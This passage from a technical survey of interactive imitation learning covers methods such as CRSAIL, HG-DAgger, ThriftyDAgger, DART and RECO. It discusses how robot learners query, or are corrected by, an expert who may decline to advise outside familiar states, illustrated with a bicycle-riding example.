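All the crashes here end in the same position, so density-weighted querying alone asks about the bicycle on the ground. After a few refusals, the learner with the extra classifier asks about the gentle lean instead. The steep wobble remains a candidate, and the learner will ask about it once the committee agrees about gentle leans.

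But this weighting makes the learner ask fewer questions near the border of K, where an answer may show how to avoid leaving K. It also gives no value to a refused question, although the learner can learn a good deal about where K ends from a refusal at a state with a 50% chance of an answer. If refusing takes the expert much less time than answering, the learner can ask more such questions. Judah and colleagues assume that every question takes the same effort to answer, but acknowledge that this is too simple, since related questions may take less effort than unrelated ones.

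### Why the policy stayed the same

The 2014 paper does not explain why the earlier algorithm left its estimate of the policy unchanged after a refusal, but a likely reason is that the usual update requires an action. When the expert names an action, Bayes' rule multiplies each candidate policy's probability by the probability that the policy gives to that action. A candidate policy specifies only actions, so it gives no probability for a refusal.

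The learner can still use a refusal, because a refused state must be off the expert's path. Any candidate policy that reaches that state cannot be the expert's, so the learner can simulate each candidate and rule out those that do, without asking further questions. This can rule out even a candidate that agrees with every answer the expert has given, which no ordinary update could do.

Applied strictly, this rule could discard all five candidates in the committee early in training, when all of them may fall. With continuous measurements such as the angle of lean, a candidate will almost never pass through exactly the refused state, so the learner also has to decide how close counts. Instead of discarding candidates, the learner could lower each one's weight according to how often it comes close to refused states.

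### Asking about unfamiliar states

A more recent approach is to ask about states unlike any in the labelled data. *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction* (Firouzkouhi, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann, 2025) presents one version, CRSAIL, which measures a state's novelty by its distance to the fifth-nearest state the expert has labelled. If five labelled states are close by, another label there would add little, so the learner does not ask.

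The learner needs a threshold R for how far is too far, which CRSAIL sets as follows:

1. Train a policy by behaviour cloning on the expert's recordings.
2. Run it for some episodes without asking the expert anything, and compute the novelty of every state it visits.
3. Choose a fraction α, and set R so that about this fraction of the states have novelty above R.

The learner then runs a complete episode, asks the expert about every state whose novelty exceeds R, adds the answers to the data, retrains, and repeats the process. Because the threshold R stays fixed, the learner asks fewer questions as the labelled data grow and it improves, since fewer of its states are novel. The researchers found that recalculating R with the current policy largely prevented this decline, because the learner kept asking about a similar fraction of states even as it improved.

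The method of setting R comes from conformal prediction, which turns past scores into thresholds with known error rates. Its usual guarantee requires future states to be statistically interchangeable with those used in step 2. But states within an episode depend on one another and the policy keeps changing, so Firouzkouhi and colleagues treat α as a guide to the number of questions. They used values of 0.93 and 0.95, so the learner initially asks about nearly everything.

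CRSAIL was compared with DAgger and two other selective methods on three simulated robots, with 25 runs for each task. The experts were trained neural networks that always answered.

| Task | Total questions, as a share of DAgger's | As a share of the best other selective method's |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a double pendulum | 3.4% | 34.7% |
| Pushing an object to a target | 28.3% | 52.2% |
| Hopping on one leg | 36.7% | 132.9% |

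The paper's reported reduction of up to 96% comes from the pendulum. Much of it arises because DAgger keeps asking about every state after the learner has become good. Starting from 1,000 recorded states, DAgger needed 1,903 questions to match the expert, defined as earning at least 95% of the expert's reward, but asked 15,545 in total. CRSAIL needed 164 questions to match the expert and asked 254 in total. With 10,000 recorded states the difference was smaller, at 466 questions against 642.

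CRSAIL did least well on the hopping robot, whose expert usually falls after a few hops. The recordings therefore include both failures and good hopping, so a state's distance from the recorded states is a weaker sign that a label would help. ThriftyDAgger, which relies on disagreement among several policies and an estimate of safety, used fewer queries on this robot, but its best performance was slightly lower.

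*Efficient Active Imitation Learning with Random Network Distillation (2024)* also uses novelty to decide when to involve the expert, but measures it with a neural network's prediction error instead of a distance. In two kinds of video game and a robot locomotion task, its method needed fewer expert queries than earlier methods.

### When the novel states are the refused ones

CRSAIL asks its questions in states far from the expert's recordings, and many of those states are likely to lie outside K. The pendulum results hint at this overlap. CRSAIL asked fewer questions in longer episodes, and the effect was stronger when the initial dataset was larger. Short episodes in that task end in failure, so the questions were concentrated around failures, where an expert with a narrow K would be most likely to decline.

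On the bicycle, the overlap could stop the algorithm from learning anything. Suppose the cloned policy leaves K after step 45 and falls at step 50, and its states get further from the recordings as the fall develops and never come closer. A ride of 1,000 steps then contains 45 states in K and 955 outside it. With α = 0.93, CRSAIL sets R at the 71st smallest novelty score. All 45 states in K score below R, so the learner asks about none of them. It asks about 929 states outside K, and the expert refuses every time. With no new labels, the policy does not change, and the next ride goes the same way.

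An expert who always answered would have supplied 929 labels, which would at least have changed the policy. In the published pendulum tests, the episode also ended at a failure, so the learner never recorded a long run of fallen states.

Under the assumptions of this example, the expert answers any questions only if 1 − α is smaller than the share of states inside K, here 4.5%. With α = 0.99, R is the 11th smallest score, and the learner asks 989 questions and gets 34 answers and 955 refusals. The answers may help it stay upright longer, but it will ask about the fall again each time it falls, because CRSAIL compares each state only with labelled states. A state where the expert has refused never gets a label. The decline in questions that Firouzkouhi and colleagues observed would not occur until the learner stopped leaving K.

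Two changes would remove most of the refused questions. The first is for the learner to keep a list of refused states and not ask about any state within a small radius of one. A large radius would also rule out states just inside K, including those where the learner could still correct its mistake.

The other change is to ask about the novel states in the order they occurred and stop at the first refusal. In the example with α = 0.99, this takes 35 questions and still collects all 34 answers. If the learner sometimes returns to K later in the ride, stopping early loses the answers from that part. To recover some of them, the learner could skip ahead and ask one question at intervals, resuming only where the expert answers.

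Some novel states are worth asking about. The rare gust of wind in the earlier example will usually be missing from the recordings, and it may be as far from them as a hopeless fall is. Novelty scores cannot separate the two, but the expert will answer about the gust and decline to advise on the fall. A learner that can ask only a few questions should therefore ask once in each new region, and ask more only where the expert answers.

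## Keeping the learner where the expert can help

A learner asks about fallen bicycles only because its rides continue after the fall. An expert who is present during the ride can step in earlier, while they still know how to correct the bicycle's lean, which avoids the question they would decline to answer. Researchers have tried several ways to keep the learner close to familiar states. None of their experiments included an expert who could decline a question, so the conclusions about K below are inferences.

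| Method | What the expert does | What data the learner gets | Off-path states that stay uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover by the expert | Watches every ride and takes control when something looks wrong | The expert's actions from each takeover until control returns | States beyond the point where the expert steps in |
| Takeover at the learner's request | Does other work, but drives whenever the learner asks | The same, at moments the learner picks | States that its tests miss, or that it reaches before the expert can react |
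| Emergency stop | Presses a button, or supplies recordings of states | Shorter rides, with no new expert actions | Every state beyond the stop |
| Disturbed demonstration | Performs the task while noise alters their actions | Complete rides that include corrections | States further from the path than the noise pushes the expert |

### Takeovers by a watching expert

In *HG-DAgger* (HG stands for "human-gated"), a person decides when to take control. The method works as follows:

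1. Train a policy by behaviour cloning on the expert's own driving.
2. Let the learner drive while the expert watches.
3. When the expert judges the situation unsafe, they take the controls, steer back to safety and return control to the learner.
4. Add the expert's actions to the data, but only those from the stretches when the expert was driving.
5. Retrain after each batch of drives and go back to step 2.

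The researchers tested this on a car weaving between stationary cars, which were spaced about 30 metres apart in randomly chosen lanes of a two-lane road. Every learner started from a policy cloned from 10,000 of the expert's actions and received up to 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, the HG-DAgger learner improved faster and more steadily than learners trained with DAgger or with further cloning. DAgger's results became unstable in the later rounds, when the human controlled the car less of the time and, the researchers suspect, gave worse labels.

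They also trained and tested policies on a real car with simulated obstacles. Over roughly a kilometre of driving, the cloned policy left the road six times and had one collision. DAgger's policy left the road once and had one collision, and HG-DAgger's did neither. A single event would change the comparison with DAgger, and the researchers treat these results only as a reason for more tests.

The expert decides in which states the learner may drive, and these states form the permitted set. A takeover is useful only if it begins outside the permitted set but still inside K. If a cycling instructor lets the bicycle lean as far as they can correct, a moment's delay takes it past that limit. If they grab the handlebar at the first wobble, they stay well inside K but never demonstrate how to recover from a steeper lean.

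The right margin depends on how quickly things go wrong. A car moving at 5 metres per second travels 5 metres if the driver takes one second to react. The HG-DAgger researchers advise against using the method where a person cannot recognise danger and respond quickly.

Wang and Kantor (2026), in *Policy-Calibrated DAgger*, encountered this problem with a simulated robot arm that had to reach an engine lever through a cramped space. The expert was a path-planning program that took over when the arm was about to hit something or had stopped making progress. The cloned policy succeeded in 58.0% of attempts, compared with 57.4% after one round of takeovers and 58.1% after two. Most failures were collisions within the first second, so the takeovers covered few of them. In a simpler task with a flat three-jointed arm, takeovers by the same type of expert raised the success rate from 68.0% to 87.3%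 over five rounds.

Takeovers also help the learner estimate where the permitted set ends. The HG-DAgger learner is a committee of neural networks, and its "doubt" about a state measures how much they disagree. The researchers recorded the doubt at every takeover and used the average of the last quarter of these values as a threshold. In simulation, the trained policy had about 0.6 collisions per kilometre when it started from states below the threshold, and 7.5 when it started from similar states above it.

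### Learning from the decision not to take over

HG-DAgger discards the stretches in which the expert watches and does nothing. Doing nothing usually means the expert approves, because they could have taken control. *MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025) models the expert's choice of whether to intervene so that a learner can train on it.

The expert has to decide before seeing the learner's next action. The model therefore compares the action a that the expert would take with what the expert expects the learner to do. The probability of a takeover is

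Φ( ln π\*(a | s) − E[ln π\*(a′ | s)] − c ),

averaged over the actions a that the expert might choose. Here a′ is the action the expert expects from the learner, E is the average over those expectations, and c is the effort of taking over. The function Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns the result into a probability, with 0 giving 50%. The logarithms stand in for how good the actions are, since the model assumes that the expert chooses better actions exponentially more often.

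Suppose that in some wobble the expert would steer left with probability 0.9 and do nothing with probability 0.1, and that c is 1. If the expert expects the learner to do nothing, the probability of a takeover is

0.9 · Φ(ln 9 − 1) + 0.1 · Φ(−1) ≈ 81%.

If the expert expects the learner to steer left, it is only 14%.

The learner knows neither the expert's policy nor the expert's expectations. Korkmaz and Bıyık train a neural network for each, adjusting both until the model predicts the recorded takeovers and silences well. The network for the expert's policy then becomes the learner's own policy. If the expert stays silent when the model predicted an 81% chance of a takeover, training can raise either the probability of doing nothing in that wobble or the probability that the expert was expecting a left turn. One silence is therefore weaker evidence than one label, but the expert provides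 many silences without extra work.

MILE did best in four simulated tasks with simulated humans, though other methods tied with it in two. Korkmaz and Bıyık also tested the methods on a real robot arm that had to put an eight-sided block through a matching hole. The initial policy could not do this at all. MILE reached an 80% success rate after four rounds of three episodes each, while the other methods that learn from takeovers, including HG-DAgger, made little progress. In a study with ten people on the same task, MILE's model predicted takeovers better than an ordinary neural-network classifier.

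The model uses only the current state, although people often wait to see how a situation develops before they intervene. It also assumes that a person who could improve on the learner's action will do so if the gain is worth the effort. An expert who doesn't know how to correct a steep lean also won't intervene, and MILE would count this as mild approval. A separate "I can't help here" button would solve this problem by letting the researchers leave those steps out of the training data.

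### Takeovers at the learner's request

Constant watching is tiring, and one person can hardly watch several robots at once. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, have the learner ask for a takeover instead, based on two tests:

- **Novelty** is the variance in the actions that a committee of policies chooses, the same idea as in query by committee.
- **Risk** is 1 − Q, where Q is a neural network's estimate of the learner's chance of completing the task, with a discount for delay.

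The risk test is for familiar states in which the learner often fails. In one task, the learner must pick up a ring and thread it over a peg. A ring wedged against the side of the peg may appear often in the data, but the learner still needs help when it happens.

The learner hands over control when either novelty or risk exceeds its threshold. It takes control back when its action is close to the expert's and the risk has dropped below a second, lower threshold. The gap between the two risk thresholds makes takeovers longer and less frequent. The user chooses a budget, such as 1% of steps, and the algorithm sets the handover thresholds so that 1% of the states the learner has visited exceed each one. The lower risk threshold is the median risk.

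In the simulated ring task, every method started with 30 human demonstrations. SafeDAgger and LazyDAgger are earlier methods that request a takeover when they predict that the learner's action will differ greatly from the expert's.

| Method | Successes without help, out of 100 | Takeovers per training episode | Expert actions per training episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 24 | – | – |
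| SafeDAgger | 24 | 3.89 | 19.8 |
| LazyDAgger | 48 | 1.46 | 13.2 |
| HG-DAgger | 57 | 1.49 | 20.3 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 73 | 0.88 | 43.6 |

The two training columns cover only successful episodes. ThriftyDAgger interrupted the expert least often but kept them driving longest, so some of its lead over HG-DAgger may come from having more labels. Behaviour cloning received a similar amount of extra data, so more labels alone do not explain ThriftyDAgger's lead over it. Removing either test lowered the score to 49.

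In a study in which ten people each supervised three simulated robots, the robots completed 9.2 tasks on average with ThriftyDAgger and 5.1 with HG-DAgger. Participants could play a card-matching game between ThriftyDAgger's requests for help, whereas HG-DAgger required them to watch the robots the whole time. On a real surgical robot routing a cable around four pegs, ThriftyDAgger succeeded without help in 12 of 15 attempts, HG-DAgger in 10 and behaviour cloning in none.

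This method fits the bicycle poorly for two reasons. To estimate risk, the algorithm needs a signal that the learner has completed the task, and the bicycle learner gets none. The way the algorithm sets thresholds could also make the learner ask for help too late. If an early policy's states with the highest novelty and risk all come after its fall, then with a 1% budget the learner requests a takeover only once it is on the ground, when the expert can no longer help. In the ring task, the robot evidently asked early enough for the expert to rescue it, since it succeeded in all 20 attempts with help.

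In *Efficient Active Imitation Learning with Random Network Distillation*, Biré, Kobanda and colleagues (2024) base the threshold on the expert's driving instead. Their method, RND-DAgger, uses two neural networks. One has random weights that never change, and the other learns to reproduce the first network's output on the states in the training data. The second network's error is small on familiar states and larger on unfamiliar ones. The learner hands control to the expert when the error exceeds a chosen multiple of its average on the training data. The expert then drives until the error has stayed below the threshold for a set number of consecutive steps.

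The expert was in control in all the training states, so a low multiple makes the learner ask for help soon after it leaves familiar states, however long its earlier policies spent on the ground. A high multiple saves the expert's time but risks the learner asking from outside K.

Biré and colleagues used computer programs as experts in most of their tests. In a racing game, RND-DAgger's learner completed 94.4% of laps after 368 handovers during training. EnsembleDAgger, which compares the expert's and learner's actions at every step, completed 95.2% but needed 2,785 handovers. In a maze, RND-DAgger reached the goal in 71.7% of attempts after 1,214 handovers, while EnsembleDAgger reached it in 62.6% after 2,871. On a simulated running robot, however, LazyDAgger needed fewer handovers than RND-DAgger (312 against 708), although LazyDAgger's final reward was about 7% lower.

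With a human expert in the racing game, RND-DAgger performed about as well as HG-DAgger for a similar number of demonstrations, and took much less of the expert's time because the game could run at high speed between requests. But the expert has to take over immediately when asked. Biré and colleagues note that this can be impossible or dangerous, and suggest that future methods warn the expert in advance.

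### Emergency stops

An expert may know that the learner should stop without knowing how to rescue it. Ainsworth, Barnes and Srinivasa use such stops to speed up learning in *Mo′ States Mo′ Problems* (2019). Their learner, unlike the others discussed here, sees a reward at every step and improves by trial and error, so the expert does not have to suggest any actions.

The method restricts the learner to a set of allowed states. If it leaves the set, the episode ends and the remaining steps earn nothing. A supervisor can trigger the stop by pressing a button. Alternatively, the researchers build an automatic trigger from recordings that show the expert's states but not their actions, such as videos:

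1. Record n expert episodes and calculate the share of episodes in which each state appears.
2. Remove the rarest states from the allowed set, as long as the shares of the removed states add up to no more than a chosen allowance ξ.
3. During training, end any episode in which the learner enters a removed state.

The learner now has fewer states to explore. For a learner that sees rewards, one known bound on the total regret over N episodes is of order

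T√(|S|AN) + T²|S|²A,

where |S| is the number of states and A the number of actions. Halving the number of states reduces the first term by 29% and the second by 75%.

The price is that the best policy might need a state that the trigger forbids. Ainsworth and colleagues prove that if the allowed set contains every state the expert visits, the best policy within it does at least as well as the expert. If the set leaves some of these states out, that policy can fall short of the expert by at most

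T · Σ h(s),

where h(s) is the probability that the expert visits state s during an episode and the sum covers the removed states. With T = 1,000 and a sum of 0.01, the loss is at most 10 points.

This result suits an abstaining expert well. K contains every on-path state, so when each episode stops at the first refusal, a policy at least as good as the expert's is still available to the learner, though the learner has to find it.

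When the visit probabilities are estimated from n recordings, the upper bound on the loss rises to (ξ + ε)T and holds with probability at least 1 − |S|e^(−2ε²n/|S|²). For 100 states, ε = 0.01 and 95% confidence, this guarantee requires about 380 million recordings. In practice, as few as ten were enough to build a good allowed set for a small grid world in which a character crosses a slippery frozen lake.

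In that grid world, Ainsworth and colleagues removed the half of the states that the expert visited least. Two standard learning algorithms then learned far faster and scored only slightly lower. They say the speedup could be about tenfold. They also tested a pendulum and a simulated two-legged cheetah, stopping the learner when any measurement left the range seen in the expert's runs. Learning was again faster and more reliable. Without stops, many of the cheetahs flipped over and learned to scoot along instead of running.

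If the set of allowed states is fixed, a robot can stay in its starting position without ending the episode, because the expert has also visited that state. To prevent this, Ainsworth and colleagues suggest using a different set for each time step, or ending the episode when the learner has visited a state more often than the expert did.

For a bicycle learner that sees no rewards, stopping a ride early saves time and questions, though it does not supply the missing action. If the learner leaves K after step 45, stopping there allows about 22 rides in the 1,000 steps that a single ride would have taken. DAgger can then query the expert about every state before the stop, and the expert will answer. A trigger built only from the expert's path would be stricter, ending the ride at the first wobble even if the expert could have shown the learner how to correct it.

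### Disturbing the expert's own actions

*DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) adds random noise to the expert's actions during the demonstration. For example, a rider turns a bicycle's handlebar by 3 degrees, but the noise makes it turn by 5, and the rider has to correct the resulting lean. The learner trains on the action the expert intended in each state, without the noise, so the data show how to recover from small errors.

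Ideally, the noise resembles the mistakes that the learner will make. DART starts with a guess, collects some demonstrations and trains a policy on them. It then compares this policy's actions with the expert's by calculating

Σ̂ = average of (π(s) − π\*(s))(π(s) − π\*(s))ᵀ

over the demonstrated states, and uses a multiple of Σ̂ as the covariance of the noise for the next batch. For a single measurement such as the handlebar angle, Σ̂ is the mean squared difference. If the learner's angle typically differs from the expert's by 2 degrees, the noise has a standard deviation of 2 degrees. The learner will probably make larger errors on its own rides, so the user can scale the noise up. Tripling the variance gives a standard deviation of about 3.5 degrees.

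DART performed as well as DAgger on four simulated walking and running robots, while behaviour cloning did worse on two of them. On the most complex robot, a humanoid, DART's noise reduced the expert's reward by only 5%, whereas the policies that DAgger ran during training earned over 80% less than the expert.

Laskey and colleagues also asked four people to teach a real robot to push objects aside and reach a bottle. Each learner trained on 40 demonstrations. Learners succeeded in 49% of attempts after ordinary demonstrations and in 79% when the noise had three times the estimated variance. Success fell to 72% at six times the variance, perhaps because that much noise made the task too hard for the people.

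When the expert can abstain, the noise added to demonstrations must be small enough not to push the expert out of K. If it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing so at each step, about 10% of 1,000-step demonstrations will include a state for which the expert has no action. But the demonstrations could also enlarge K, just as a person who rides a wobbling bicycle for long enough may learn to handle leans that used to be unfamiliar.

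*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* explains theoretically how such noise can keep errors from growing exponentially in continuous control. It assumes an environment without randomness and an expert whose corrections make the effect of small disturbances shrink exponentially. If the environment is not stable by itself, the squared error over a whole ride without noise can still be of order Cᵀ times the error on the recordings, for some C above 1. With C = 1.1 and T = 100, this factor is about 14,000.

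Mixing clean recordings with noisy ones provably avoids this exponential growth. The noise has a fixed size and no preferred direction, and the expert demonstrates only once, without seeing what the learner does. This works because the environment amplifies the noise most in the directions where the learner's errors would also grow fastest.

Noisy recordings alone are not enough, because they follow a slightly different course from clean ones. The researchers construct a case in which this difference leaves an error of order M²σ⁴, where σ is the size of the noise and M measures how sharply the expert's policy can bend. Doubling the noise makes this error 16 times larger, and adding a moderate number of noisy recordings does not remove it. In the same case, a single clean recording is enough to identify the expert's policy.

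The theorem requires an expert who can respond anywhere near the path. If K contains only the path, even small disturbances lead to refusals, and the guarantee does not apply. The theorem also assumes that the expert's action depends only on the current state. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* reports an experiment with a scripted expert that did not meet this condition. Noise raised the success rate in some settings, but it did not clearly reduce how long the robot needed to act between observations.

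The evidence on how to choose the noise is mixed. Laskey and colleagues found that noise of the same fixed size in every direction worked badly and led to unsafe policies, but the later paper found it reliable on the simulated humanoid, where DART and DAgger sometimes did worse. The size of the noise and the share of clean recordings may explain the difference. A learner also needs less noise as its mistakes get smaller. In Wang and Kantor's flat-arm task, the best noise level was 8 to 16 times the arm's typical movement per step in the first round, but only 2 to 4 times by the fourth.

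### Combining takeovers and disturbances

Long takeovers can lead the robot away from the states where the learner needs help. Wang and Kantor describe systems from 2025 in which the person's controls follow the real robot and transmit its forces, so corrections start closer to what the learner was doing. They object that the expert still has to match the learner's behaviour.

Their own method creates disturbed copies of the states in each takeover and uses a simple controller to generate a path from each copy back to the expert's route. In the engine task, this raised the success rate to 68.8% after one round and 63.4% after two, compared with 57.4% and 58.1% for takeovers alone, with standard errors of 4 to 6 points. The expert does no extra work, but the corrections come from the controller, which can be trusted only close to the expert's route.

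Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from an Imitable Teacher*, combined noise and takeovers in a robotics competition with five simulated tasks. Their expert, a program with full knowledge of the simulator, demonstrated each task with noise in its actions and took over when the learner stalled or was about to make certain mistakes. The team came second out of 16 with a score of 0.947, against 0.430 for the organisers' baseline.

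The hardest task was inserting a letter-shaped peg into a slot. With plain demonstrations, the learner succeeded in 13 of 80 attempts. A later version, with takeovers and several changes to the demonstrations, succeeded in 61. Many of the remaining failures came from the takeovers. After taking control, the expert raised the gripper by 2 centimetres, whereas in its demonstrations it moved straight down. The learner copied both movements and often hovered at the height where they cancelled out. The team changed the takeovers so that the expert continued from the current height, and added another round of them. Failures in which the robot never grasped the peg then fell from 88 to 11 out of 480 attempts.

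## Returning to familiar states without advice

None of these methods guarantees that a learner stays inside K. If it leaves, an abstaining expert cannot tell it how to get back, so it has to find a route using other information, such as how the environment responds to its actions. A route that works only some of the time can still save much of the reward the learner would otherwise lose.

### When recordings or a simulator are enough

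Some tasks do not require off-path advice. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) divides tasks into three regimes according to what the learner needs. It assumes unlimited recordings, so the only remaining problem is covariate shift, the difference between the states in the recordings and the states the learner meets.

| Regime | Can the learner represent the expert's policy? | Does the expert sometimes visit every state the learner reaches? | What is enough |
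|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Yes | Not required | Recordings |
| Goldilocks | No | Yes | Recordings and a simulator |
| Hard | No | No | An expert who answers questions about the learner's states |

In the Goldilocks regime, the recordings contain every state that matters, but in the wrong proportions. Suppose the bicycle leans 10 degrees in one of every 10,000 recorded states when the expert rides, but in one of every 100 states when the learner rides. The lean is then 100 times as common for the learner as in the recordings. Behaviour cloning gives it little weight in training, so a learner that cannot get everything right may neglect it. If C is the largest such ratio for any state, the regret of behaviour cloning is at most the smaller of TCuε and T²ε. On the bicycle with stabilisers, with C = 100, u = 5, T = 1,000 and one error in 10,000 recorded states, these are 50 and 100 points.

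Spencer and colleagues correct the proportions with a method called ALICE, which asks the expert nothing:

1. Run the current policy in a simulator and record the states it visits.
2. Estimate how many times more often the learner visits each recorded state than the expert does.
3. Retrain on the expert's recordings, multiplying the penalty for each error by this ratio.
4. Repeat with the new policy.

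The regret is then at most uT(ε + γ), where ε is the reweighted error rate and γ is the error in the estimated ratios. With accurate ratios and the same error rate, the bound for the bicycle with stabilisers falls to half a point, the same bound DAgger would achieve with an expert who answers every query.

Both of these regimes remain solvable when the expert abstains. The easy regime needs no off-path advice. In the Goldilocks regime, the learner reaches only states that the expert sometimes visits, so these states lie in K and the expert would answer questions about them. When recordings are limited, asking may even be more efficient, as it was for the rare gust of wind.

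Refusals matter in the hard regime. DAgger still works there for off-path states inside K, but outside K the learner has neither recordings nor answers. Spencer and colleagues consider an interactive expert unavoidable in this regime, yet FAIL, a 2019 algorithm that fits their own framework, offers a partial way around it. FAIL trains a policy so that the states it reaches next resemble the expert's. The expert need not have visited the learner's current state, but the method requires **one-step recoverability**, which means that from any state the learner is in, some policy can return it to the expert's distribution of states in a single step. No rider can straighten a steep lean that quickly, and Spencer and colleagues accept that the condition is often very strong.

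They also found that common benchmarks mostly fall in the easy regime. With 25 recorded expert runs, behaviour cloning scored within the expert's margin of error on nearly all of seven simulated control tasks. A good score on such a task is therefore weak evidence that a learner can return to familiar states from anywhere.

### Finding a way back in the recordings

Ponnambalam, Oliehoek and Spaan (2021), in *Abstraction-Guided Policy Recovery from Expert Demonstrations*, developed RECO, a method that uses only the expert's recordings, without a simulator or practice. In a 2020 workshop version, Ponnambalam and colleagues compare it to looking for a shop when road works force a detour. The sensible thing is to get back to a familiar street and follow the remembered route from there.

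Their main test is a taxi on a grid of 25 squares. The state consists of the taxi's two coordinates, the passenger's location and the destination, which gives 500 states. Suppose the taxi is on a square that the expert never crossed on this particular trip, but did cross while carrying someone else. RECO can reuse the moves from that other trip by ignoring the passenger and the destination. Leaving out variables in this way is called **state abstraction**. The method has four steps:

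1. Choose the variables that matter for getting back, here the two coordinates.
2. Assume that each recorded move would have the same effect whatever the values of the ignored variables.
3. Build a planning problem from these moves. Reaching a fully recorded state earns 1, and a move that the expert never made from that square ends the attempt with nothing.
4. Solve it with rewards that shrink by 5% per step, so that shorter routes are worth more.

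A state three steps from the recordings has a value of 0.95³, or about 0.86. A value of zero means the recordings contain no way back. At run time, RECO copies the expert in recorded states, follows the planned route in other states with a positive value, and requests an action from a human everywhere else.

A learner that asked for help in every unrecorded state still needed it in 60% of test episodes after 150 recorded trips. RECO needed almost no help after about 80 trips and earned nearly as much reward as the expert. In each state, this version of RECO chose from several abstractions the one that kept the most information while still offering a way back to familiar states. On a larger grid with 3,600 states, RECO asked for help in under 10% of episodes, compared with more than 60% for plain imitation.

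The human in these tests never refused to give advice. If the expert could decline, some of RECO's remaining requests would go unanswered. The learner could also make better use of the answers it does get by returning to any state where the expert has given advice, as well as to the recorded states. This would shorten some routes and add new ones.

RECO depends on a suitable abstraction. If the designer kept the taxi's horizontal position but ignored its vertical one, the plan might include an eastward move that works in one row but hits a wall in another. The recordings must also contain the moves needed for the route. For the bicycle, the designer could ignore the tyres' position and the angle to the goal, so that a correction recorded on one stretch of road would apply on any other. But if the expert never leaned steeply, no abstraction will produce a correction for a steep lean. RECO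 can therefore help mainly with difficulties that the expert has already handled elsewhere.

Even when a route exists, it may be harmful. RECO has no information about the true reward, so Ponnambalam and colleagues acknowledge that they can't draw any conclusion about how good its routes are. For example, an expert might take a rough track only when the taxi is empty. With an abstraction that ignores the passenger, the taxi could take the same track with someone on board.

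Park and Lee (2026), in *Is Online Interaction Necessary for Recovery?*, also train recovery from existing demonstrations. They alter the robot's reading of its own position, then train it to produce a plan whose later part matches the demonstration. The earlier part is unconstrained, so the robot can use it to return to the demonstrated motion. This made three types of policy more robust across 51 simulated manipulation tasks. However, training on recordings alone provides no check that the robot could physically make the return, so the approach seems better suited to small displacements than to events like a fall.

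### Rewarding the learner for resembling the expert

A learner that can practise may discover routes that no recording contains, but it needs a way to tell whether it is doing well. **Inverse reinforcement learning** supplies one by inferring a reward function from the expert's behaviour. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as a game in which the learner chooses a policy π and an adversary chooses a reward function f from some class F:

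min over π, max over f in F, of V_f(π\*) − V_f(π).

V_f(π) is the average total reward that π would collect if f were the true reward. The adversary looks for the function in F under which the expert's recordings outscore the learner's rides by the most. The learner then trains to score higher under that function, and the two steps repeat. If the learner comes within Δ points of the expert under every function in F, and F contains the true reward, the learner's regret is at most Δ.

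Under an early policy, the bicycle spends most of its time on the ground, so the adversary can distinguish the policy from the expert by rewarding an upright bicycle. This reward gives the learner a signal even in states where the expert would decline to advise. The learner still has to find the right action, which it can do by trying several and seeing which leads back to states like the expert's.

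Swamy and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, this kind of trial and error takes on the order of A^T interactions with the environment to get even halfway to the best possible reward, where A is the number of actions and T is the number of steps. With five actions and 20 steps, that is about 95 trillion. *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) illustrates the waste with a tree of paths, where the expert takes only one. A standard algorithm has to try every branch to find out that it earns little, even though the reward function was designed to favour the expert's branch.

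The class F determines what counts as resembling the expert. If F includes only functions of the bicycle's lean, the learner gets the same reward for straightening up with a gentle correction as for swerving across the road, so it may choose the harmful swerve. A richer class can distinguish them, but it can also penalise harmless differences from the expert, such as riding a little further to the left.

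### Starting practice from the expert's states

The recordings show which states a good rider passes through, and the learner can begin its practice there instead of at the start of the ride. Swamy and colleagues' algorithm MMDP trains a separate policy for each step, working backwards:

1. Place the learner in states that the expert reached at the final step, and train a policy for that step.
2. Place it in states that the expert reached one step earlier. Let it try an action at random, then finish the ride with the policy it already has.
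3. Use the results to train a policy for the earlier step, again with an adversary choosing the reward function.
4. Continue until the learner has a policy for the first step.

Ignoring logarithmic factors, this requires on the order of T⁴A²/ε² interactions in total, where ε is the error allowed in each step's training. With five actions, 20 steps and ε = 0.01, that is about 40 billion interactions. Doubling the number of steps multiplies this figure by 16, whereas it squares the 95 trillion.

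The drawback of this saving is that the regret can be as large as T²ε, as with behaviour cloning. The policy for step 300 is trained on states that the expert reached at step 300, not on states that the learner's own mistake at step 200 would lead to. Resets therefore make it easier to learn how to stay near the expert's path, but the learner does not learn from resets alone how to return to it.

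Trial runs can still help the learner avoid mistakes from which it could not return. Swamy and colleagues describe a task with three rows, in which the expert always stays in the middle row and only the bottom row is bad. Suppose the learner's policy for step 2 wrongly moves down 1% of the time, and every later policy goes straight ahead. Behaviour cloning copies the expert at step 1 and stays in the middle, so over 1,000 steps it loses about 10 points on average. MMDP tries out the whole run and finds that moving up at step 1 is safer, because a wrong move down at step 2 then leads only to the middle row. The learner leaves the expert's path on purpose and needs no advice about the row it moves to. This works only if the adversary's reward functions treat the top two rows as equally good.

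A practical version, FILTER, mixes resets to the expert's states with ordinary starts, so that the learner also practises in states that its own behaviour leads to. An even mixture worked better than resets alone in simulated walking tasks, but using only resets was best in mazes. Swamy and colleagues gave each learner 25 expert demonstrations and made the walking tasks harder by sometimes replacing the learner's action with a random one. In four of the five environments, FILTER found good policies much faster than the same approach without resets.

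Every reset state comes from the expert's path, so it lies inside K, and the learner can use it without asking the expert anything. However, the learner must be able to start from any of these states. A simulator can set a bicycle upright at full speed in the middle of a turn, but nobody can do that reliably with a real bicycle.

### When the expert's states are the wrong destination

Resets and recovery both assume that the expert's path is a good place for the learner to be. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) studied learners that cannot do everything the expert does, perhaps because a robot has fewer joints than the person it copies. In a test with a simulated four-legged robot in a maze, an obstacle blocked the expert's route for the learner. Practice from the expert's states did not help, because the learner could not reach the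 goal from most of them by the route open to it. The only algorithm that solved the maze reset the learner to states from a different policy, which had taken the open route.
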